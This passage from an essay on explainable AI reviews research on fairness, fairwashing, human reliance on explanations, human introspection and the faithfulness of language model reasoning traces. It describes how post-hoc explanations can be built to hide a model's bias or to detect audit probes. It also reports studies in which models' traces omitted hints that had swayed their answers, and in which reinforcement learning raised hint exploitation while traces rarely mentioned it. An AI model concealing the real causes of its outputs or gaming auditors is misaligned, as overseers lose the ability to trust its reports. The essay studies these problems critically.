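Once people have agreed on a measure of bias, they can constrain training to limit it. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) gives examples from the COMPAS data in which a program searched for an accurate list while limiting the gap between groups. When the limit applied to the share of each group labelled as likely to reoffend, the list was right 58.1% of the time, with a remaining gap of 0.040. When it applied to how often that label was correct, accuracy was 64.2% and the gap was 0.005. The invented figures above suggest why the second limit lowers accuracy less. A rule based on prior offences can already be equally reliable in both groups, but it would have to change a great deal to label equal shares of them as likely to reoffend.

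Readability helps people see how the program met the limit. One of the lists has a line that predicts reoffending for women with more than three prior offences, and a court could decide whether to single out women in this way. A network might meet the same limit by equally questionable means without anyone noticing.

Black-box models may still be more accurate for the same amount of bias. Jo, Aghaei and Benson (2022), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, held the permitted disparity fixed and found that their trees were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the best complex models. The study compared particular methods on popular datasets, so it neither confirms nor refutes the theorems, but its result agrees with them.

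Some methods for reducing bias also make a model harder to interpret. Ferry and colleagues describe methods that transform the inputs before training to remove their correlation with group membership. A column that held income may then hold a number with no everyday meaning, so a short rule based on it explains little. Other methods leave the model unchanged and adjust its outputs for each group, so a person who reads only the model can't tell how the final decision was made.

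### Explanations that make a biased model look fair

A bank that keeps its black box and attaches a post-hoc explanation has another way to hide a bias. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how an organisation could do this deliberately. Its program, LaundryML, generates many short rule lists that imitate an unfair black box and searches for one that closely matches the black box's decisions but appears much less unfair. It found such lists for models trained on real data.

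Suppose the bank's network refuses 100 of 1,000 creditworthy applicants in one district and 200 of 1,000 in another. An explanation that predicts 150 refusals in each district could disagree with the network about only 50 people in each. It would then match 95% of the network's decisions but show no gap between the districts. An inspector who took that agreement as proof of a good explanation would miss the bias, but could find it by counting the network's own refusals in each district.

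Explanations of single decisions can also be manipulated. Some of the altered applications behind the bank's refusal letters contain combinations of facts that no real applicant would have. A dishonest bank could add a component that detects these copies and scores them fairly, while still giving real applicants the biased score. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) reports that Slack and colleagues made variants of LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, understate a model's unfairness.

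More careful auditing of explanations may not solve this. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when the black box's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. It also describes a theoretical result that, under natural assumptions about an explanation method, someone can construct data and models for which the method cannot tell a fair model from an unfair one. Auditors can still use explanations to find many real biases, but not to certify that a model has none.

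Explanations can mislead even when nobody is dishonest. Ferry and colleagues report that explanations of fair models can wrongly suggest that the models rely on race, as in Rudin's rearrest example, and that explanations are often less accurate for minority groups. Even if every letter telling applicants what to change is true, one group may face a much harder task than another. For example, one group might typically need to pay off $1,000 of debt to get a loan, while another would need to pay off $5,000.

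A common way of using explanations makes some of these problems worse. Most studies of bias in language software that *Beyond XAI* discusses used methods that assign each input a share of the credit for an output. An auditor can see that race or gender receives little credit and conclude that the model is fair. The four-line list would pass this check because it doesn't use race, but it would still have the racial gaps in its errors.

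### Whether explanations lead to fairer decisions

Many researchers claim that explainable AI has fairness benefits, but they don't agree on what those benefits are. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 175 articles, grouped their claims into seven typical ones and added caveats. An explanation may report a bias, reduce it or make people feel fairly treated, and it may do any one of these without the others. Ferry and colleagues note, for example, that the choice of explanation method changes how fair people think a model is.

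In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions, and some of the AI advice they received came with a visual explanation of the model's bias. Their decisions were significantly fairer with these explanations than with unexplained advice or no AI, and their positive decisions were more often correct. The explanations made the software harder to use and did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. An experiment this small could easily have missed a modest effect on automation bias. Because the explanations told people about the model's bias directly, the result is better evidence for measuring bias and reporting it to users than for requiring a model whose workings they can read.

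## Whether people catch errors when they can see the reasoning

A readable rule or an explanation prevents a wrong decision only if someone notices that the model's output is wrong and overrules it. Researchers test whether people do this by giving them a model that is sometimes wrong, showing only some of them how it reaches its outputs, and comparing the two groups' decisions.

An overall gain in accuracy doesn't show that people catch errors. Suppose a model is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, and people accept 80% of its outputs regardless of whether they are right. People decide correctly when they accept a right output or reject a wrong one, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. If an explanation raises their acceptance rate to 90%, they decide correctly in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, but catch only 10% of the model's errors instead of 20%. *In Search of Verifiability*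 (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises this doubt about studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. The most useful experiments therefore report results separately for the cases the model gets wrong.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 lay people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side using a linear regression. Some saw its formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the predictions were almost always identical, so the groups differed mainly in how the researchers presented the model.

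The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that saw no model. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ten ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact black box. They would have done better to follow it more closely, because the model was more accurate than they were.

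The last apartment, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, nearly as much as the $726,000 added by the apartment's 726 square feet. People who could see the formula corrected this excessive prediction less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

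The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. In a third experiment, participants wrote down their own price for every apartment before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who didn't. In a fourth, some participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again did worse if they got no warning. The warning led everyone to correct the model more, and the formula then made no significant difference. So the harm was avoidable, but seeing the formula did not help people correct a large mistake in any of the four experiments.

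### Faulty explanations and a biased model

A post-hoc explanation might help people in a different way, by revealing that a network relies on the wrong things. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photographs. Most saw a neural network's guess first, and some also saw a saliency map. The real maps mainly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face. Other participants saw maps from a second network, trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age, or random maps that highlighted the background. The guess always came from the same fairly good network, whichever map participants saw.

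| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Network's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and real map | 8.0 |
| Guess and second network's map | 8.5 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 |

The network's guesses helped, but adding any map made no significant difference. The groups were large enough that a difference of a full year would probably have shown up. People who saw faulty maps did not move significantly further from the network's guesses, even when those guesses were poor. People gave the random maps an average of 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the real ones. Presenting the network as a teammate called Pat, with no map, led to the same average error as showing the real maps.

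People lost little by ignoring the faulty maps, because the maps did not describe the network that had made the guesses. One participant thought the AI did a poor job of recognising faces but that "the ages sound mostly correct", which was a fair judgement of a network whose average error was 8.5 years.

One experiment with clinicians paired a bad model with explanations that could reveal its flaws. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest x-rays and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw two cases without AI predictions and six with them. In three of the six,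 the predictions came from a systematically biased model. About half the clinicians also saw images that explained the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some of the biased model's explanations clearly pointed to irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations appeared to recover 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. They may therefore have helped modestly, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

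Specialists also seem to gain more from predictions than from explanations of them. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. The experiment is weaker evidence about catching errors because it measured accuracy over all the scans.

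### Whether explanations expose bias

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 lay people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI's recommendation was right for eight biographies and wrong for six. All six errors followed a gender stereotype, as the AI labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

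A third of the participants saw no explanation. The others saw highlighted words from one of two simple models that made the same 14 recommendations. One model relied on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife".

Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that participants were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones. These differences were not significant. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 57.1%. People who saw gendered highlights were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation than people who saw job-related ones, but their overrides were no more accurate. Those who rated the AI as least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who rated it as most fair.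 The ratio of helpful to harmful overrides was about the same regardless of how fair people thought the AI was.

The highlights did affect bias, measured as the gap between how often participants mistook female and male professors for teachers. Without explanations, they made this mistake for 41.3% of the women and 21.9% of the men. Gendered highlights cut the gap from about 19 points to 9.7 because participants became more likely to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one, and to call a man a teacher. Job-related highlights widened the gap. They accurately described a model that used no obviously gendered words, and participants overrode that model least, although it made the same stereotyped errors. An employer who added such explanations to reduce bias could increase it.

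### Whether people understand interpretable models better

These experiments leave open whether people understand interpretable models better. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 168 people who worked in education and 168 in property. The education models predicted whether a student would fail the final year of school, and the property models predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box that combined many trees, with or without a post-hoc explanation. Participants predicted each model's output for one case and named the factor that most affected its predictions overall.

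Participants did about equally well with interpretable models and black boxes on both tasks. In education, they were best at predicting the output of the black box that came with no explanation. They were worst at naming the most important factor in the decision trees, often because they picked the factor at the top of the diagram even though the instructions showed that another mattered more.

Everyone in this experiment, including those with a black box, saw a ranking of the factors by overall importance, so the black boxes were less opaque than usual. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants misread the question about importance as being about a single case. The tasks measured whether people knew what a model would do, not whether they could tell when it was wrong. In the apartment experiments, the people best at predicting the model were no better at correcting it.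 Clearer evidence that people understand interpretable models better would therefore not show that they catch more errors.

### Explanations written by language models

Many explanations now come from language models, in ordinary sentences. Some of these models state reasons in a reasoning trace, which they write while working through the problem and before giving the answer.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested five groups of 25 high-school graduates. Each participant judged eight answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could not easily check the answers themselves. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly.

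| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, traces led people to accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces, like one-sided arguments, persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, though still nearly half. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone typically shifts the difference between two groups by about seven percentage points, as much as the apparent benefit.

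People can do much better when they can check each step. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them traces from GPT-5, typically about four steps long. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or facts, and the researchers had planted one error in some traces. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the planted errors and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of the sound traces. When the trace gave a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the sound traces, yet more participants chose this format as their favourite than any other.

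Each participant checked only one trace in each format, so these percentages are imprecise. The task was also easier than catching a real error, because the mistake was always visible in the text, whereas a language model can reach a wrong answer for reasons its trace leaves out.

Access to evidence may help people catch errors more than explanations do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which people checked a language model's verdicts on factual claims. They could open two passages of evidence for each claim, and 64% opened both every time. Explanations did not increase people's reliance on wrong verdicts. Participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. Palod and colleagues describe a similar result from Kim and colleagues (2025),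 who found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 are somewhat more encouraging than the earlier ones. Written reasoning can help people find errors if they can check it step by step or against evidence. A letter that gives an applicant's debts as the main reason for a refusal does not let people check the network's prediction in either way.

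### Why seeing the reasoning often fails to help

One proposed cause is too much information. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw the eight-fact formula had the most information about the model but were the worst at predicting its outputs and at estimating ordinary prices. In Bell and colleagues' education study, participants who found a system confusing were much worse at predicting its output, except when the system was the black box with no explanation.

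Seeing the reasoning can also give people misplaced confidence. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, half of all the answers were wrong. When people called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% when they called the trace unhelpful. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that contained no information about the AI produced levels of trust similar to those from real explanations.

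Fok and Weld emphasise a third cause, that people often have no independent way to tell whether an answer is right. When shown no explanation, Palod and colleagues' participants judged 80.0% of answers correctly if they said they already knew the solution, but only 46.7% if they said they couldn't solve the problem. A loan officer always lacks the answer, because nobody yet knows whether the applicant will repay. The officer can check that the application lists the applicant's debts correctly and can object to an improper reason, but cannot check whether the prediction is right.

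This may explain why general efforts to make people more careful achieve little. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises research in which measures such as making people think before seeing the AI's answer reduced overreliance but didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on it. The warning about bathrooms was more useful because it identified the apartments where people should doubt the model.

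### Developers and experts who read a model before its release

Rudin and Caruana could reply that these experiments tested the wrong people on the wrong task. They have in mind developers and experts who study a whole model at length before anyone uses it, and who can change it. Most participants in the experiments were lay people, who spent about six seconds on each photograph or ten to thirteen minutes on all 14 biographies.

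Reviewers who check a model before release need to find a fault only once, while doctors have to catch each wrong prediction it causes. If a faulty term would cause 100 wrong predictions a year and doctors would notice 20 of them, the other 80 would still affect patients. If reviewers notice the term and correct it before release, they prevent all 100.

The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment were experts, so medical training alone is not enough to catch a model's errors. But each clinician saw only three of the biased model's predictions and never studied the model as a whole. A highlight on the bones in one elderly patient's x-ray may look like a quirk, but a developer who saw the same highlight in 50 elderly patients would have good reason to investigate. The developer could see this pattern using post-hoc explanations of a black box, so the example supports careful review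 before release more than readable models.

There is some evidence that such reviews work. Doctors recognised the asthma pattern in the pneumonia project as soon as they saw the rule. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found a weakness in their own model by reading its formula, although the same formula failed to help their participants. They saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they invented the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. They write that this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box.

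Bell and colleagues had a similar experience while preparing their models. They noticed that zip codes were always the most important factors, and removed them partly because zip codes correlate strongly with race in the United States. Using them to predict house prices for tax purposes could have repeated the effects of redlining, the outlawed practice of treating neighborhoods differently because of who lived there. But the researchers were training both black boxes and interpretable models, and developers can measure which factors matter most in either kind.

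These accounts come from people who found a fault, so they don't show how many faults the same people missed, or whether a team with a black box would have found as many by testing it. A developer with a black box could have found the bathroom problem by changing the number of bathrooms, but only if they had thought to try it, while anyone who read the formula would have seen the $350,000.

A controlled experiment could measure how large that advantage is. Researchers could plant the same faults in a readable model and a black box, give teams of developers and doctors several days with one or the other, and count the faults each team found. The black-box teams would need to be allowed as many tests as they wanted, since LeCun would have them look for faults by testing.

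## Human explanations and the charge of a double standard

The participants in those experiments had to judge a model's reasoning, but their own reasoning might not have met the same standard. If people often don't know why they decide as they do, and society lets them decide anyway, then requiring machines to be interpretable looks like a double standard. Whether it is one depends on how well people can report their reasons and why anyone accepts those reasons.

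### How well people know their own reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it.

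Another of their experiments resembles the case of a loan officer who reacts to an applicant's accent. Students watched an interview in which a college teacher with a European accent behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version found the accent attractive, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. The second group said that the accent had made them like the teacher less, when in fact their dislike had changed how they heard the accent.

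Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord in motion, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned this hint. Everyone who had earlier seen a useless hint credited that one.

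These results don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in general, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. (They add that their own guesses about what would influence people were mostly wrong too.) The stockings experiment also shows an influence on the group but not which individuals it affected, since some of those who chose the pair on the right would have chosen it anyway.

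*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and at most 26% when the researchers included what people said in an interview afterward. They explained choices they had not made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as choices they had made. Some cited features that only the substituted face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

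Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025, *Restoring sight in choice blindness*) suspected that many people notice the swap but keep quiet. They ran two similar experiments on a computer, without a card trick, and gave people five seconds to look at the picture before explaining their choice. Afterward they told people that pictures had been swapped and asked which ones.

| Experiment | Swaps reported at once | Swaps reported at once or later |
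|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces | 13% | 26% at most |
| Grassi and colleagues, color photographs | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces | 60% | 72% |

Ten of the 41 people in the photograph experiment never mentioned a swap while it was happening, but later identified 6.7 of the eight swaps on average. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. In both experiments, people's pupils widened more after swaps they didn't report than when they saw the picture they had chosen, which suggests surprise. The evidence is weaker in the face experiment, which is closer to the original. People in that experiment later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at once, so they may have missed or forgotten many of the others.

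This criticism suggests that people are less blind to their choices, but not that their explanations are more reliable. Eight of the ten silent participants admitted that they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. A loan officer who knowingly invents a reason for a refusal helps the applicant no more than one who does so unknowingly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection differently, arguing that sceptics have confused awareness of a decision process with knowledge of what caused the decision. Even if this is right, the applicant wants to know what caused the refusal.

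People explain their choices much more accurately when they are deliberately weighing known facts. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent, each described by nine facts such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each fact, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted each person's choices. The average correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. In a third study, about films, it was 0.57. A group of 147 decision scientists had expected 0.44 for homes.

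Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy were worse at reporting that participant's weights than the participant was. So participants were probably not just inferring their weights from their own choices. But participants had an advantage over the observers, because they knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose.

These results are compatible with the stockings experiment. The nine facts were on the screen and people knew they were weighing them, but hardly anyone would consider position a reason to prefer one pair of stockings. A loan officer could be right about how heavily an applicant's debts counted and still not know that the applicant's accent had counted too. A bank could use the method of Morris and colleagues to fit a weighted sum to the officer's past decisions, just as it does to its network's scores, and compare the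 result with the officer's stated reasons. It would need a record of applicants' accents to find their effect.

### Why a judge seems easier to understand than an algorithm

People may demand less explanation from human decision-makers because they think they already understand how humans decide. *The Human Black-Box*, by Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, tested this in three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online. Participants rated how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm made a decision, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half of them first had to explain the process in detail.

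| Decision | Person: rated at once | Person: rated after explaining | Algorithm: rated at once | Algorithm: rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Assess job applicants from video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnose a disease from a scan | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain a judge's reasoning lowered people's confidence by about two points, compared with one for an algorithm. Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that a judge does the same. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at judging a defendant's risk and others that ordinary people are bad at it. Trying to explain a judge's reasoning lowered the rating by 1.38 points in the first group and 0.48 in the second. The drop for an algorithm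 did not differ significantly between the groups.

The ratings measure how well people feel they understand a decision-maker, not how well they actually do. But they suggest that trust in human judgement rests partly on an illusion. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that demanding more transparency from inscrutable but more accurate algorithms than from people may harm society. As The Psychologist pointed out, "more accurate" is an important qualification, and it requires evidence in each field.

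### The argument for equal standards

The best-known version of the charge comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. One of their targets is a British parliamentary committee, which had held in 2018 that nobody should use an AI system for decisions with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could fully explain them. The committee was willing to delay the use of neural networks for this reason. In outline, Zerilli and colleagues argue that:

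1. Human decision-makers are opaque, but society accepts their decisions if they can give ordinary reasons.
2. Machines can provide reasons that are at least as good.
3. Therefore, people should not demand more than this from machines.

Zerilli and colleagues use "ordinary reasons" to mean the beliefs and aims people cite when explaining one another's behaviour. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that explains her decision, and a record of her neurons would only obscure it. They think people should have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but that it should take a similar form, which would not require anyone to examine a network's weights. For example, a car insurer could tell a driver which facts raised or lowered the price, or that the driver would have qualified for the cheapest rate by doing no more than 10% of their driving at night.

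They also answer several reasons for treating machines differently. One reason is that a single algorithm may decide millions of cases. They reply that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that the standard should depend on what is at stake rather than on who decides. Another is that people face punishment for bad decisions. They reply that people need this incentive only because they have motives that can lead them to decide badly. They also doubt that human institutions are as open as they seem, since appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

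The reply about scale is incomplete. Loan officers differ in their prejudices, so an applicant who meets a hostile one can try another branch. If every branch uses the same network, a fault in it will affect the applicant at all of them. This justifies closer scrutiny of a widely used model, although that scrutiny could be more testing.

### Whether machines can give equally good reasons

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that a machine's decisions cannot always be explained by ordinary reasons. A network that recognises dogs may rely on a quantity such as the seventh power of one pixel's value divided by the cube of another's. It might be true that changing a pixel would reverse the answer, but that explanation would not resemble a reason a person could give. A simpler model could translate the calculation into everyday terms, but Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations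 would then apply.

This objection is stronger for images than for loans. The inputs to the bank's network are facts such as debts and missed payments, so the bank can at least tell an applicant which changes would have led to approval. Identifying the main reasons is harder when forty small effects combined to produce the refusal, but a loan officer who had weighed forty facts would face the same difficulty.

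The philosopher Uwe Peters describes another difference between human and machine explanations. People who give a reason commit themselves to it. If a manager says that an applicant lacked experience and then hires someone with even less, colleagues will object, so the manager has an incentive to follow the stated rule in future. A reason that was false when the manager gave it can therefore become true of later decisions. A program that explains a network's outputs does not change how the network makes later decisions.

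Peters supports this with follow-up studies of choice blindness. People who had explained choosing a face they had not actually chosen tended to choose that face later. In a similar experiment, people gave reasons for a political view opposite to the one they had expressed, and some still held the new view a week later. If many participants notice such swaps and play along, as Grassi and colleagues found, some people in the follow-up studies may only have been keeping up the pretence. But Peters's account also includes people keeping to a stated reason for the sake of appearances.

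The commitment does nothing for the applicant whom the officer has already refused because of an accent. It may help the next applicant, if the officer now feels bound to approve anyone with low debts. It could also do harm, if the officer starts refusing others for a reason that was only an excuse. A bank that wants its stated reasons to govern later decisions can do this much more reliably by writing them into a rule and using that rule as the model.

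Peters adds that experts' hunches often began as explicit lessons. A doctor who can no longer say why a patient looks ill may have learned the signs from a textbook years ago, while a network finds patterns in data that no one has approved. Peters accepts that people absorb prejudices in the same way, so the argument supports trusting some hunches without showing which ones.

### Whether equally good reasons would be enough

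Even if machines could explain their decisions as well as people do, it could still be reasonable to ask for more, because the stockings experiment shows that the human standard is low. Treating people and machines equally could mean raising the standard for people. If an applicant's accent sways a loan officer who doesn't mention it as a reason, the bank has grounds to stop relying on the officer's stated reasons and to compare its officers' decisions across groups of applicants, as it would compare a neural network's.

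People also accept human decisions for reasons other than the explanations given for them. Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that the crucial difference is what lies behind the explanations. Human thinking evolved slowly, is much the same from one person to the next, and goes wrong in familiar ways. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on very different data for very different goals. Two systems with equally good explanations may therefore not be equally safe.

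Hill's examples range from an AI that destroys humanity while carrying out its instructions to one that discriminates in ways nobody has thought to look for. The argument holds without the first example. Some networks have diagnosed Covid-19 from the text printed in the corner of an x-ray, which a radiologist would not do. Hospitals have built their checks around the ways radiologists tend to fail, and these checks may not catch a network's stranger failures.

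This is a good reason to examine machines more closely, but Hill goes further and concludes that they should be more transparent. LeCun could accept everything Hill says about unfamiliar failures and ask for broader tests instead. Transparency is more useful than broader tests when a failure is so unfamiliar that nobody would think to test for it, which was Caruana's point about the pneumonia network.

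Günther and Kasirzadeh argue more directly that people should expect more of machines because they can get more from them. Zerilli and colleagues agree that important decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made. Engineers can inspect a program's design, record every step and change whatever they find wrong, but nobody can do this with a brain. Designers are also responsible for what they build. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that the higher standard should be the default, but they accept that the benefits of a powerful black box could override it.

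Their example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed off Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. A program that controlled the aircraft's angle relied on a single sensor. The sensor failed and sent a false reading, so the program pushed the nose down. The ordinary kind of reason would be that the program "believed" the nose was too high. That would be true but incomplete, because engineers would not learn from it that they should stop relying on one sensor.

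The example shows why investigators need access to a machine's design. Engineers had written the flight program and could already read it, so the example is not evidence for interpretable models in particular. It also does not show that passengers needed the same explanation as investigators. Zerilli and colleagues' argument is strongest when the explanation is for the person affected, who may find two clear sentences more useful than a network's weights. But investigators and regulators need to find faults, and the difficulty of inspecting brains does not justify leaving a machine uninspected.

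### Reasons given by language models

In 2019, explanations of machine decisions were mostly lists of factors. A language model can now give reasons as fluently as a loan officer. To test whether these reasons are the real ones, researchers have planted a hint and checked whether the explanation mentions it, much as Maier did with people.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which researchers at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and checked whether two models acknowledged the hints in their reasoning traces. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that acknowledged it, so a detailed trace was not a sign that the model had included everything relevant. In a related test, reinforcement learning,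 which rewards a model for successful outputs, led models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned this in their traces less than 2% of the time.

Anthropic also compared a model's explanation of how it added two numbers with its internal computation. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two processes in parallel. One estimated the sum and the other worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had learned to add and to describe addition from different evidence, and nothing in its training had required the two to agree. The same is true of a person who says they chose a pair of stockings for its quality.

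Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The share of these cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did, so developers may be able to raise it.

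The rate also depended on the type of hint. Traces acknowledged only 53.9% of hints that relied on agreement with the user, and 35.5% of those that relied on consistency. Many high-stakes uses involve the first kind of influence, such as when a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis before asking for a second opinion. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

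Users who see only a model's final answer may miss influences that researchers can find in its reasoning trace. A keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. If a bank used such a model and sent applicants only the final answer, that answer could omit an influence recorded in the trace. These percentages are rough, because it is often unclear whether a passage acknowledges a hint. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

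On this evidence, language models resemble people in their unreliability, since both can give a sensible account that leaves out the factor that led to their answer. Slightly less than a third of Maier's subjects mentioned the hint that had helped them, a rate between those of the two models that Anthropic tested. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, though, and the best of Young's models did far better.

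A model's account is much easier to check, however. Researchers can ask the same model the same question again with only the hint removed. They can't do this with a shopper, who will remember the stockings, so Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups. A bank could likewise run thousands of applications through a language model twice, changing only the applicant's name, and count how often the decision changed. This supports Günther and Kasirzadeh's view that more is possible with machines, but such testing doesn't require an interpretable model.

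Reasoning traces also complicate Peters's claim that a machine's explanations have no effect on its decisions. The model computes its answer from a text that includes the trace, so a stated reason can influence the decision. Young cites experiments in which researchers cut traces short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answers changed. The size of the effect varied by task. But the influence normally ends with the conversation. If a model generates an explanation for one applicant that only debts matter, it has no record of that explanation when it assesses the next applicant, unless the bank supplies one.

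### What the law requires

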